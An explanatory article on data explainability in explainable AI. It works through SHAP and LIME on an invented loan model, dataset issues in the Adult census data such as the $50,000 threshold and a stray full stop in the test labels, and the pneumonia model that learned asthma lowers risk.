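# Data explainability in explainable AI: explaining the training data as well as the model's decisions

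## What XAI explains, and why the training data count

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Most of its methods explain a model's decisions, such as why it flagged a scan or turned down an application. A smaller body of work, on data explainability, aims to explain the training data as well, including what they contain, where they came from, how people processed them and what they lack.

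AI systems were once easier to explain. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used handwritten rules and could list the ones behind a diagnosis. Machine learning systems learn patterns from data, usually in a form that people can't read directly.

### A loan model

Take an invented bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of 1,000 past loans, and these are its training data. Each record holds two features, which are the facts the model may use as inputs: the share of the borrower's income that went on debt payments, and the years the borrower had spent in their current job. Each record also holds a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. Here the label is whether the borrower repaid, and 800 of the 1,000 did. Four of the records might look like this:

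| Debt payments, share of income | Years in current job | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 | repaid |
| 41% | 1 | defaulted |
| 30% | 9 | repaid |
| 35% | 2 | defaulted |

A training program adjusts the numbers in a mathematical formula until the formula's outputs fit the labels in the records well. The finished formula is the trained model. For a new application, it returns a probability of repayment, and this bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.70.

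With two features, the model could be a small decision tree that anyone can follow from top to bottom. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues call such a model directly interpretable in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019). Real lenders use many more features, and a neural network may combine them through millions of adjustable numbers, none of which stands for anything a loan officer would recognise. Such a network is called a "black box" because its inputs and outputs are visible but the route between them is obscure, often even to engineers who have the whole model in front of them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists this opacity among the features of AI that make harm more likely, along with the fact that people often do not know an AI system is affecting them.

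Now Dana applies. Debt payments take 38% of her income and she has been in her current job for one year. The model returns 0.50 and the bank refuses her. Someone investigating might ask what is in the 1,000 records and how the bank got them, which is a question of data explainability. They might ask how the model works in general, for instance whether it always counts a short time in a job against applicants, which is a question of model explainability. Or they might ask why the model gave Dana 0.50. An answer produced after training is a post-hoc explanation, though post-hoc methods can also describe a model's behaviour as a whole. People tend to treat all these questions as "explaining the AI", but a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

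### Scoring the features

Feature attribution, a popular way to answer Dana's own question, gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. Most examples in the literature use one of two methods, both of which only require running the model many times, without examining its internals.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of Dana's application, for example with a little more debt or another year in the job, and records what the model returns for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily. The weights in that sum are the scores. They describe how the model behaves for applications similar to Dana's, and may be quite wrong for an applicant with very different finances.

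SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It starts from the model's average output, then fills in Dana's features one at a time and notes how the output moves. To leave a feature out, it typically substitutes values from other people's records and averages the results. Suppose the outputs are these:

- with neither of Dana's features filled in, 0.80
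- with only her debt, 0.60
- with only her time in the job, 0.75
- with both, 0.50

If debt goes in first, it lowers the output by 0.20 (from 0.80 to 0.60). If it goes in second, it lowers it by 0.25 (from 0.75 to 0.50). SHAP averages over the possible orders, so debt scores −0.225. Time in the job scores −0.075, the average of −0.05 and −0.10. The two scores add up to −0.30, the difference between the average applicant's 0.80 and Dana's 0.50. With dozens of features, the number of possible orders is enormous, so the software often has to approximate the scores.

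Both results are local explanations, which concern a single output. A global explanation describes the whole model's behaviour. To get one, the bank could average the size of the SHAP scores over thousands of applicants to see which feature generally matters most. Alternatively, it could train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the first closely enough for people to study it instead.

The software toolkit that Arya and colleagues released with their paper includes a test, called faithfulness, of whether the feature scores match the model's behavior. It replaces the feature with the highest score by a "no information" value, records the model's new confidence in its original answer, restores the feature and moves on to the next. The result is φ = −ρ(θ, p), where θ is the list of scores, p is the list of resulting confidences and ρ is the ordinary correlation between them. A high φ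 means that the model's confidence tends to fall most when the test removes the features with the highest scores. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't test whether the training data are sound, so a model that learned something wrong from bad records could still have perfectly faithful explanations.

### Reasons for explaining the data

The most general argument for examining the training data is that they shape what the model does. According to *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024), any patterns a model learns come from its data. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023), a review of medical applications, calls explaining the data critical for much the same reason. These are statements of principle, not experimental findings. The 2024 survey also acknowledges that methods for exploring data do not explain the model itself. Two models trained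 on the bank's 1,000 records could give Dana different scores, and studying the records alone would not show which model the bank had bought.

*The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) makes the more specific point that knowing a dataset is unbalanced helps a user understand why the model does badly on labels with few examples. At the bank, a model that always predicted "will repay" would be right for 80% of the past loans but would miss every default. So even before training a model, the bank can tell from the 800-to-200 split where to look for errors.

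Training data can also leave people out. Suppose Dana has done the same bookkeeping work for eight years but set up her own company a year ago. Nearly all of the bank's past borrowers were salaried employees, because its staff used to turn the self-employed away. An employee with one year in a job may have been out of work before that, whereas Dana's one year only reflects when she registered her company. Her score of −0.075 for time in the job correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the model learned the pattern from people in a different situation. Feature attribution divides an output among the columns in the data, and the bank never recorded self-employment, so self-employment gets no score. The applicants it refused never had the chance to repay, so they have no labels either. An analyst could check for this problem by comparing the model's errors across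 groups, but would first need to think of the group and then find some members of it with known outcomes.

A chart of the 1,000 records would show debts, job tenures and repayments, but it also would not show that the self-employed are missing. To notice that, someone has to compare the records with the people who apply, or know how the bank collected the records. Data explainability therefore has to include data provenance (the record of where data came from and what people did to them before training) and written documentation such as datasheets, as well as statistics.

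### The data branch in IBM's taxonomy

Several groups arrived at the idea around the same time but meant slightly different things by it. Arya and colleagues at IBM Research published their paper to accompany AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit of eight explanation methods. They organized the field as a small decision tree of questions for the person who wants an explanation. The user first chooses between a static explanation and an interactive one, which allows follow-up questions. The user then chooses between understanding the data and understanding the model, and only on the model side goes on to choose between local and global explanations.

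The toolkit had two methods for data. ProtoDash picks out a small, varied set of records that represents a dataset, and gives each record a weight. DIP-VAE, a neural network method for images, is designed to find high-level properties that vary independently of one another. Both methods summarise what is in the data, so running ProtoDash on the bank's records would return a handful of typical borrowers, nearly all salaried, and nothing about the applicants whom the staff had turned away.

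Arya and colleagues also use a loan to show how the tree works. A loan officer who wants to check an approval looks at similar past applicants. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and gets a method that searches for small differences that would have altered the decision. A bank executive wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall, and gets a surrogate model. All three follow the model branch of the tree, and none of them asks about the data. Even methods that explain a prediction by its most influential training examples, a form of training data attribution, belong to the model branch, because they explain an output. IBM's toolkit was nonetheless the only one of the nine compared in the paper that offered any data explanations.

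### Pre-modelling explainability

In a 2019 series of articles, Bahador Khaleghi instead divided the field by stage. Pre-modelling explainability comes before the model is built, explainable modelling during, and post-modelling explainability after. The last article, Towards Data Science's *The How of Explainable AI* (2019), describes the first two stages as relatively minor areas of interest, with most XAI researchers working on the third. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (2020), a review, likewise found that most of the effort went into interpreting predictions.

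That review divides work on datasets into four kinds:

- exploratory analysis, which means statistics and charts
- standardised descriptions of datasets
- features that people can understand
- summaries that shrink a dataset to a manageable size

*Pre-modeling Explainability*, a set of university lecture slides by Pastor (2024), illustrates the third by converting exact ages into "young", "adult" and "senior". This choice affects later explanations because people can understand a LIME or SHAP score only as well as they understand the feature it belongs to. If the bank had given its model a compressed mixture of forty financial ratios, Dana would learn only that "component 7" had counted against her.

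Data explainability is a loosely defined category. For Pastor, describing a dataset means recording why somebody made it, how they collected it and what uses suit it. In *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021), standardisation mainly means converting inconsistent files, such as the balance sheets of a company's many subsidiaries, into a common format. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* classifies DeepLIFT as pre-modelling, although DeepLIFT traces the contributions of neurons inside a trained network and would ordinarily be considered feature attribution. Ali and colleagues later gave data explainability a firmer place as one of the four axes of their XAI framework.

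### The "data explanation" in UK guidance

In Britain, the idea came from data protection. An independent review of the AI industry in 2017 recommended a framework for explaining AI decisions, and the government gave the job to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The two bodies published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020, according to SCL's notice of the same title (2020).

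The document is advice on good practice, not a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*. The ICO marked it as under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, but has not withdrawn it. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the regulator listed it among the existing guidance it is building on. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will carry more legal weight. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

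The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation. The "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for a decision, and LIME or SHAP scores would belong there. The "data explanation" is a separate type, and the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* includes two kinds of data in it. The first is the data used to train and test the model: their sources, how people collected and labelled them, who checked their quality, and what the organisation did to make them representative. The second is the data about the person that went into the decision. For Dana, the 1,000 old loan records are the first kind and the two numbers on her application are the second. She could inspect and correct her own numbers without learning anything about the old records. Even if the bank published a full history of those records, it might not tell her that it had her debts wrong.

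The distinction matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. In its account of data explanation, the ICO links challenges to the input data, which may be incorrect, irrelevant or missing something important. Information about the training data is meant to reassure people that the organisation made responsible choices. The ICO covers grounds for complaint about the training data under another type, the "fairness explanation", which addresses whether the dataset represents the people affected and which it does present as a basis for a challenge. Organisations may decide that a given person does not need all six types of explanation. Dana's two numbers are accurate, so she has nothing to correct. Her case against the bank rests on the self-employed people it never lent to, and she will hear about them only if the bank has looked into this and chooses to tell her.

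## The four-axis framework and its census income example

The ICO's six types of explanation describe what an organisation might tell someone like Dana, but researchers have more often classified explanation methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023), a review of 410 articles published between January 2016 and October 2022, uses a four-axis scheme that gives data its own axis. The axes are data explainability, model explainability (here mostly designing models that people can follow), post-hoc explainability, and assessment of explanations, which covers ways to check whether an explanation is any good.

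Ali and colleagues argue that an explanation from only one axis may leave people with an inadequate understanding. They also say that developers gain most from knowing how the model works and uses the data, while domain experts and end users mainly want to know why it gave a particular result. Dana would therefore need a post-hoc explanation, although her best complaint against the bank was about its old loan records.

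The assessment axis covers surveys of users' satisfaction and trust, tests of how well people do a task with an explanation, and computed measures. People tend to prefer simple explanations, so relying only on their ratings could favor explanations that are convincing but wrong. One computed measure is fidelity, which the faithfulness test in IBM's toolkit also tries to assess. Fidelity to a model has no meaning for a chart of the training data, because the chart doesn't describe a model. Most of the assessment methods in the review are for explanations of models and their outputs.

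For the other three axes, Ali and colleagues wrote 20 questions that explanations should answer. The table paraphrases all six data questions and puts some of the others beside them. Questions in the same row are not meant to correspond.

| About the data | About the model | About an output |
|---|---|---|
| D1: What sort of information is in the database? | M1: What makes a parameter, objective or action important? | P1: What is the reason for the prediction? |
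| D2: What can we infer from the data? | M3: What would follow from adjusting a parameter? | P3: Which variables have the most influence? |
| D3: Which portions of the data matter most? | M4: How does the system carry out an action? | P4: What if the information changes? |
| D4: How is the information distributed? | M5: How do the parameters relate to one another? | P5: What has to hold for the result to stay the same? |
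| D5: Would using fewer dimensions improve performance? | M6: Which factors does the system consider or disregard? | P6: Could anyone do something to get a different outcome? |
| D6: Would summarising the data give a better explanation? | M7: Which techniques does it use to reach a goal? | P7: Why is a certain decision essential? |

An analyst could answer most of the data questions from the records alone, before training a model. D5 is an exception because finding out whether fewer features improve performance requires training models and comparing them. None of the six questions covers who collected the records, why, or whom they left out. The data axis includes written descriptions of datasets, which cover some of this, but someone who worked through D1 to D6 could miss that information.

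### Looking through the census data

The paper's running example is a dataset usually known as Adult. Each row describes one person, and the label records whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* page, which distributes the data, lists features such as race, sex, family relationship, weekly working hours, and capital gains and losses. According to UCI's original notes, Barry Becker extracted the records from the 1994 census database. The donors split the 48,842 rows at random into 32,561 for training and 16,281 for testing.

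Ali and colleagues imagine a developer whose income classifier turns out less accurate than hoped. The developer starts with exploratory analysis, checking each column's range, average and number of missing values, and drawing charts. The charts are necessary because datasets with similar statistics can look quite different when plotted. The example uses Google's Facets.

It shows that the classes are unbalanced. By UCI's count, 23.93% of the people earned more than $50,000, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 76.07% of the time. The bank's 800-to-200 split has the same problem.

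Facets also flags capital loss because a high proportion of the values are zero. The flag is a reason to investigate, since a zero could mean either that a person had no capital loss or that nobody recorded one, and the two look identical in a chart. If the zeros are genuine, as seems likely because most people never have a capital loss, they don't need to be corrected.

Other charts need even more care to interpret. A parallel coordinate plot draws each person as a line running across all the features. Ali and colleagues conclude from theirs that age and education help separate the high earners, while capital gain does not and could be dropped. But a column that is zero for most people can look useless in such a plot and still be decisive for classifying the few who made a large gain. It would be safer to train the model with and without the column before dropping it. They also use t-SNE,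 which compresses many columns into a two-dimensional map. Three ways of measuring the distance between people separated the classes reasonably well and a fourth did not, so the map depends partly on which measure the analyst picks.

The data axis also includes building features that people can understand. Adult's equivalent of the bank's "component 7" is a column named "fnlwgt". According to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, the name stands for "final weight", and statisticians adjust such weights so that the survey agrees with independent estimates of the US population. The weight roughly reflects how many people a record represents. A SHAP score for fnlwgt might correctly describe what the model did, but no one would accept it as a reason why a person probably earns less than $50,000.

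Standard descriptions of datasets, such as datasheets and "nutrition labels", are meant to pass this sort of information from a dataset's makers to its users. UCI's notes are an early and much shorter version, but they are still useful. For example, 3,620 of the rows contain unknown values, and a developer might delete them. The share of people earning more than $50,000 is 23.93% with those rows and 24.78% without them, which implies that only about 13% of the people in those rows earned that much. Deleting the rows would therefore remove a group that is poorer than average.

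Written records also help when a dataset's history is misreported. Ali and colleagues write that the data came from "the employment board", but according to the notes the source was the census. The error is small and does not affect their charts, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know whom the data represent.

The axis can also include knowledge graphs, structured maps of how the concepts in a field relate to one another, which can supply background and vocabulary for explanations.

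### A full stop in the test file

The Facets display also showed that the label values in the training data differ from those in the test data. Ali and colleagues warn that testing a model on such data would give an incorrect assessment, and they attribute this to "the label imbalance problem".

Label imbalance normally means that one answer is much more common than another. Adult is unbalanced, but the imbalance should be almost the same in both files. The donors split the rows at random, and with files this large the shares of high earners would rarely differ by more than a percentage point.

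The labels differ in punctuation. They are ">50K" and "<=50K" in the training file, but each ends with a full stop in the test file. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.tabular.adult*, part of a software library that loads the dataset, strips this full stop from the test file's labels. A tool that compares text values would treat the two versions as different answers, and this is almost certainly what Facets detected.

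The full stop can badly distort test results. Suppose a developer's code turns every label that exactly matches ">50K" into a "yes" and everything else into a "no". All 16,281 test labels then become "no". A perfect model would predict "yes" for about 24% of the people in the test file, but those predictions would all count as wrong, so the model would score about 76%. A model that always predicted "no" would score 100%.

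Ali and colleagues are right that the assessment would be incorrect, but their diagnosis would lead the developer to the wrong remedy. Collecting more data on high earners, or giving them more weight in training, would leave the full stops in the test labels. Deleting them fixes the problem. The chart showed that the files differed, but identifying the difference required looking at the raw values.

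A caption in the paper describes the chart as showing 16,282 training points, but the training file has 32,561 rows. The test file has 16,281 rows, plus a first line that isn't data, according to a comment in TorchUncertainty's code. The chart probably shows the test file, with that line counted as a person.

### Prototypes and criticisms

The data axis also includes methods, such as ProtoDash, that summarise a dataset with a few of its records. A prototype is a typical record, and a criticism is one that the prototypes represent badly. Criticisms are included to stop the reader from thinking that everyone is typical. Ali and colleagues illustrate both with the ages and weekly hours in Adult, choosing the prototypes by hand. They also describe MMD-critic, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2016 to find both automatically.

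MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets of records are. The method begins with a rule for how similar any two records are. Real applications usually let similarity fade with distance, but for a small example, let it be 1 if two people work the same number of hours and 0 if they don't. Take 20 invented workers, of whom nine work 40 hours a week, nine work 20 hours and two work 80 hours. The developer wants two prototypes. For any candidate pair, the method computes:

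MMD² = (average similarity among the prototypes) − 2 × (average similarity between prototypes and records) + (average similarity among the records)

The averages include the similarity of each record to itself. A low result means the prototypes resemble the dataset. With one 40-hour worker and one 20-hour worker as prototypes, the result is 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 + 0.415 = 0.015. With one 40-hour worker and one 80-hour worker, it is 0.5 − 2 × 0.275 + 0.415 = 0.365, a much worse match. A large dataset has too many possible combinations to try, so the method uses a greedy search, adding the prototype that improves the result most at each step.

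To find criticisms, it then computes a "witness function" for each record, which is the record's average similarity to the whole dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes. This is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 for the 40-hour and 20-hour workers, and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for the 80-hour workers. The method selects an 80-hour worker as the criticism because 0.1 is furthest from zero.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to make decisions using images chosen to summarise a dataset. Ali and colleagues report that people who saw prototypes and criticisms did better than those who saw only prototypes. This is better evidence than most data techniques have, because it shows that the summary helped people make decisions.

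Like ProtoDash, though, the method can only show records that the dataset contains. According to Hugging Face, Adult includes only people over 16 who had an income above $100, worked at least some hours each week and had a survey weight above 1. The criticisms therefore can't include anyone without paid work, however many the developer asks for.

### The $50,000 threshold

Suppose a model trained on Adult gives a 45-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week a 10% chance of earning more than $50,000. If the model's average output is 24%, her SHAP scores must add up to −14 percentage points. They might be −10 for her hours, −6 for her sex, +2 for her age and 0 for the other features. Someone worried about discrimination would want to know that her sex lowered the prediction, and none of the charts or summaries of the dataset shows this.

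However, the scores explain an estimate of whether she earns more than $50,000, a threshold that someone chose. If the threshold had been the median income, the model's average output would have been near 50% and all of her scores would probably have been different, even though nothing about her had changed.

Ding and colleagues examined this choice in 2021, and *Smallset Timelines* (2022), a paper on documenting how people prepare data, summarises their critique. Hundreds of papers on fairness in machine learning had used Adult, and its income threshold was at the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women. So only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women counted as high earners, compared with 24% of everyone in the dataset. A model that always answers "no" is right for 76% of people overall but for 88% of Black people and 89% of women, so by accuracy alone this useless model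 seems to serve those two groups especially well.

A chart of the labels by sex would also show the 11%, but not that the figure depends on a threshold chosen by the dataset's makers. This affects what a developer might do about it. If the imbalance simply reflected the world, the developer could only compensate for it, for example by giving the rarer class more weight, but if it comes from the choice of threshold, the developer can ask for a different one. Adult cannot be relabeled with a different threshold, because the file records only which side of $50,000 each person's income was on.

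The income threshold can change measured fairness even when the model makes no errors. One common measure, demographic parity, compares how often a model gives each group a favourable prediction. In an invented example, five women earn $20,000, $28,000, $38,000, $45,000 and $55,000, and five men earn $22,000, $33,000, $39,000, $58,000 and $70,000. With the threshold at $50,000, a perfect model predicts a high income for one woman and two men, a gap of 20 percentage points. With the threshold at $35,000, it does so for three women and three men, and the gap is zero.

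To give researchers more freedom, Ding and colleagues built Folktables, a tool that creates datasets from a newer source, the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS), with an adjustable threshold and adjustable filters. *Smallset Timelines* reports an experiment with it on 2015 data from California, Connecticut and Utah. The default filters follow Adult's closely. An alternative version dropped two of them, the minimum income and the minimum hours, because people who did not work or who reported losses are still people whose income a model might have to predict. The median income fell in all three states:

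| State | Median with all four filters | Median with two filters |
|---|---|---|
| California | $36,000 | $22,500 |
| Connecticut | $45,000 | $30,200 |
| Utah | $31,100 | $23,500 |

The filters also mattered when the threshold stayed the same. In California, 43.8% of women had incomes above $36,000 under the default filters, compared with 29.4% once the two filters were removed. Two research groups could therefore use the same state, year and threshold, and even perfect models would predict high incomes for very different shares of women.

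As a remedy, *Smallset Timelines* proposes a picture called a Smallset Timeline. It follows five to 15 example rows through the preparation of a dataset and uses colour to mark the values that each step changed, added or deleted. Software can choose the rows so that every step visibly affects at least one of them. Captions give the reasons for the steps and need to be specific. For one family of datasets on software defects, different researchers have recommended 18 and 20 checks for implausible values, so a caption reading "we ran the data checks" would not let anyone repeat the work.

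Some later fairness research varies or avoids the threshold. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses a reconstructed version of Adult. It sets the threshold at the median by default, then moves it to see what changes. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses no threshold. Its models predict the logarithm of income for people in California, and it compares the whole distributions of predicted incomes for different racial groups. But it still involves a decision about whom to include, since it keeps only people over 18 with a positive income and a recorded class of worker.

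### A framework with six components

The threshold does not fit neatly into the four axes because it is neither part of the model's workings nor a reason for one output, and none of the questions from D1 to D6 leads to it directly. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader framework called Holistic XAI. It has six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the channel that communicates explanations to people.

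Their question bank has 112 items, compared with 20 in the four-axis framework. It covers users who are domain experts, data analysts or data scientists. An AI agent built on a large language model would choose suitable explanation methods for each user and put the results into ordinary language.

When engineers hand a model over to its users, they might supply a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have explained the model. A road-safety manager or a doctor may instead want to know whether the data sources are reliable in all the conditions where they'll use the model. The list doesn't include that information, so Paterakis and colleagues want explanations to cover data provenance as well as the model's quality.

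Adult shows why the extra components could be useful. The choice of $50,000 would fit under the set-up of the analysis, and Adult's filters belong with the data. The full stop in the test file distorts the measured quality of a model without affecting what the model learned. In the four-axis framework, all three would have to go under data explainability, if anywhere. Still, extra categories don't guarantee that anyone will ask the right question. Someone with 112 questions to answer may well skip the one about where a threshold came from, particularly if the data came already labelled.

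### Is describing data a form of explanation?

Data explainability does not fit easily within either framework's definitions. Ali and colleagues define explainability as revealing "the decision-making mechanisms of models", and Paterakis and colleagues define XAI as research on explaining a model's predictions. By either definition, a histogram of census incomes is not an explanation, because it involves no model. Paterakis and colleagues can avoid the contradiction because they separately define Holistic XAI as explaining every aspect of the machine learning process. The four-axis framework includes data explainability in XAI but does not widen its definition to cover data.

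This is partly a dispute about the word "explanation", which people use in different ways. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, observes that people mostly use it for individual predictions, but Sarkar also counts accounts of who built a model, for what purpose and with what data. One of the definitions that Ali and colleagues quote, an attribution of causal responsibility, gives a more useful test than the word itself. If the dataset's makers had set the income threshold elsewhere, the labels would have been different and so would the model trained on them, so the threshold is part of why the model behaves as it does. The average age of the people in Adult is just a description if it is reported without any link to the model's behaviour. Much of data explainability is also just description until somebody connects it to something the model got right or wrong.

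Critics can also object that the data category is too loose. Ali and colleagues include physics-informed neural networks in it, but building physical laws into a network, such as the equations that govern a turbulent flow, is a way of designing a model. It is meant to make the model easier to interpret and better at handling new cases. These networks are also missing from the list of techniques that opens the paper's discussion of data. Prototypes and criticisms appear both as a data technique and as a post-hoc one.

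The overlap for prototypes is easier to defend than the inclusion of physics-informed networks, because a developer can use MMD-critic to summarise a dataset before any model exists and can also use prototypes to explain a prediction by pointing to similar cases. A reasonable rule would be that an explanation belongs to the data if it stays the same whichever model someone trains on them. This rule would include the class balance, the filters, the threshold and a summary of the records, but exclude physics-informed networks and the question of whether dropping features would improve performance. The category would be smaller and clearer, with little lost, because the excluded techniques could move to another axis.

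A more practical problem is that the training data may be unavailable. Sarkar points out that by the time people use a model, its developers may have withheld or destroyed the data to protect privacy, security or intellectual property. The data may also be too large for anyone to know. ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million labelled images, would take 50 people nearly 300 working days to check at 30 seconds an image. The text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take 1,000 people almost four years to read. When people can't examine the data, explanations have to attribute every error to the model, and nobody can tell whether an answer is original or copied from the training text.

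This is a serious obstacle for methods that need the records, including charts and prototypes, but less so for provenance. The facts that mattered most about Adult fit into a few sentences, and a company could publish a similar description of its own data without releasing any records. Outsiders would have to trust the description, and someone would need to have written it down while the data still existed.

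Sarkar still thinks an explanation that leaves out the data is poor, and compares it to explaining a river's course by the motion of its water while ignoring the valley. Similarly, the main reply from the two frameworks is that an explanation should cover the whole process that produced a result, from collecting the data to presenting the output. This is convincing for Adult, because even a perfect account of how a model separates people at $50,000 would not explain why the threshold was set there or why everyone in the data had a job.

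But an explanation that covers everything can be useless to the person who asked for it. One of Ali and colleagues' own standards is that an explanation should contain no more information than required, and Sarkar notes that too much information overwhelms users. Paterakis and colleagues let their AI agent choose much of what to include, but it would have to identify a threshold or a filter as important before it could mention it. Researchers wrote hundreds of papers using Adult before they scrutinized its threshold in this way.

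## The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project called Cost-Effective Health Care wanted to use machine learning to decide which pneumonia patients to treat at home, a decision that could kill people if it went wrong. Home treatment is much cheaper, and for low-risk patients it is also safer, because hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system. The researchers planned to predict each patient's chance of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

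*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one of the programs learned if-then rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, since asthma already makes it hard to breathe.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. They had presumably also learned that asthma lowers risk, but nobody could read them to check. The researchers knew several ways to remove that pattern, such as retraining the network without the asthma column, but they worried more about patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending pregnant patients home. The project therefore went ahead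 only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

This decision probably reduced accuracy less than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They report that on one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The same figures appear in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where a rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's 0.863. The 0.77 was also odd, because logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on fewer patients.

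### The records

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the larger of the project's two datasets. The company MediQual had collected it, mainly to compare death rates between hospitals after adjusting for how ill their patients were. It covered 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988, and 14,199 of the adults in it met the project's criteria for pneumonia. The researchers used 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing.

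Medical experts chose 46 features, including age, existing illnesses such as asthma and cancer, blood tests and findings from chest X-rays. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% did. None of the features recorded the treatment patients received, and everyone in the data was a hospital patient.

The "admission" findings were the most abnormal ones from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital. A model could therefore rely on a reading taken after the doctor had decided whether to admit the patient.

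### Reading an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to these records two decades later with a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for some pairs of features

where the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability of death p. The training program learns a separate function f for each feature, and a person can view each one as a graph. In logistic regression, every such graph has to be a straight line. Here, the age graph could stay flat until 50 and climb steeply after 66. The model had 56 terms, of which 10 were for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that people can't easily read.

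The model makes a prediction by adding a number from each graph to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 82 years old adds 0.20. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.30 and the patient's other features add up to zero. The total is then −2.3, a risk of 9.1%. Without the asthma term, it would be −2.0, or 11.9%.

These graphs are the model itself, so they can't misdescribe it as LIME or SHAP scores can. Each graph is a global explanation, and a patient's point on it is a local one. The new model's graph showed asthma lowering the risk of death, as the old rule had. This explanation was correct, and the pattern was in the records, but the graph didn't show why people with asthma survived pneumonia more often.

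In another graph, the risk for heart rate barely changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When Caruana and colleagues checked the data, they found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, and that the value was zero for 91% of patients. A note under the list of variables in a 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, had already explained that the database used zero both for normal values and for values missing from the medical record. The graph led indirectly to a fact that was already documented, but it also showed that the coding had affected the model.

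### Intensive care

Caruana and colleagues attribute the asthma rule to how hospitals treated these patients. People with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The labels recorded outcomes after treatment, so a model trained on them might have recommended sending asthma patients home, even though so many had survived because of intensive care.

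The paper gives no figures for this explanation, and the 46 features could not have provided any. The 1997 study lists asthma as a feature but reports no asthma rule. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule learner, doesn't report one either. The explanation is medically plausible and comes from people close to the project, but it is their account of clinical practice, not a published measurement.

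An invented example shows how treatment could reverse the apparent risk. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 pneumonia patients, half of whom have asthma:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 65 of 1,000 died (6.5%) |
| Without asthma | 3 of 100 died (3%) | 108 of 900 died (12%) | 111 of 1,000 died (11.1%) |

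Patients with asthma were more likely to die than other patients, both in intensive care and on the ward. Yet they were less likely to die overall, because most of them were treated in intensive care, which was more effective. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A model that has no information about treatment can use only the last column, so it learns that asthma lowers risk. If all 1,000 asthma patients had gone to the ward and died at the ward's rate of 20%, 200 would have died instead of 65.

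A hypothetical second hospital treats everyone on an ordinary ward. Its patients with asthma recognize breathing trouble, so they come in earlier, when pneumonia is easier to treat. As in the first hospital, 65 of the 1,000 patients with asthma die, and 111 of the 1,000 without it. If the other recorded features also match, the two hospitals' tables are identical, but only the first hospital's asthma patients owe their low death rate to intensive care. Nobody could tell the hospitals apart from these tables, even with more patients, better algorithms or cleverer charts. Someone would have to add a column for treatment or ask the doctors.

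The real model also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the same uncertainty applies to these patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating further before anyone edits the model.

### Different answers to "why"

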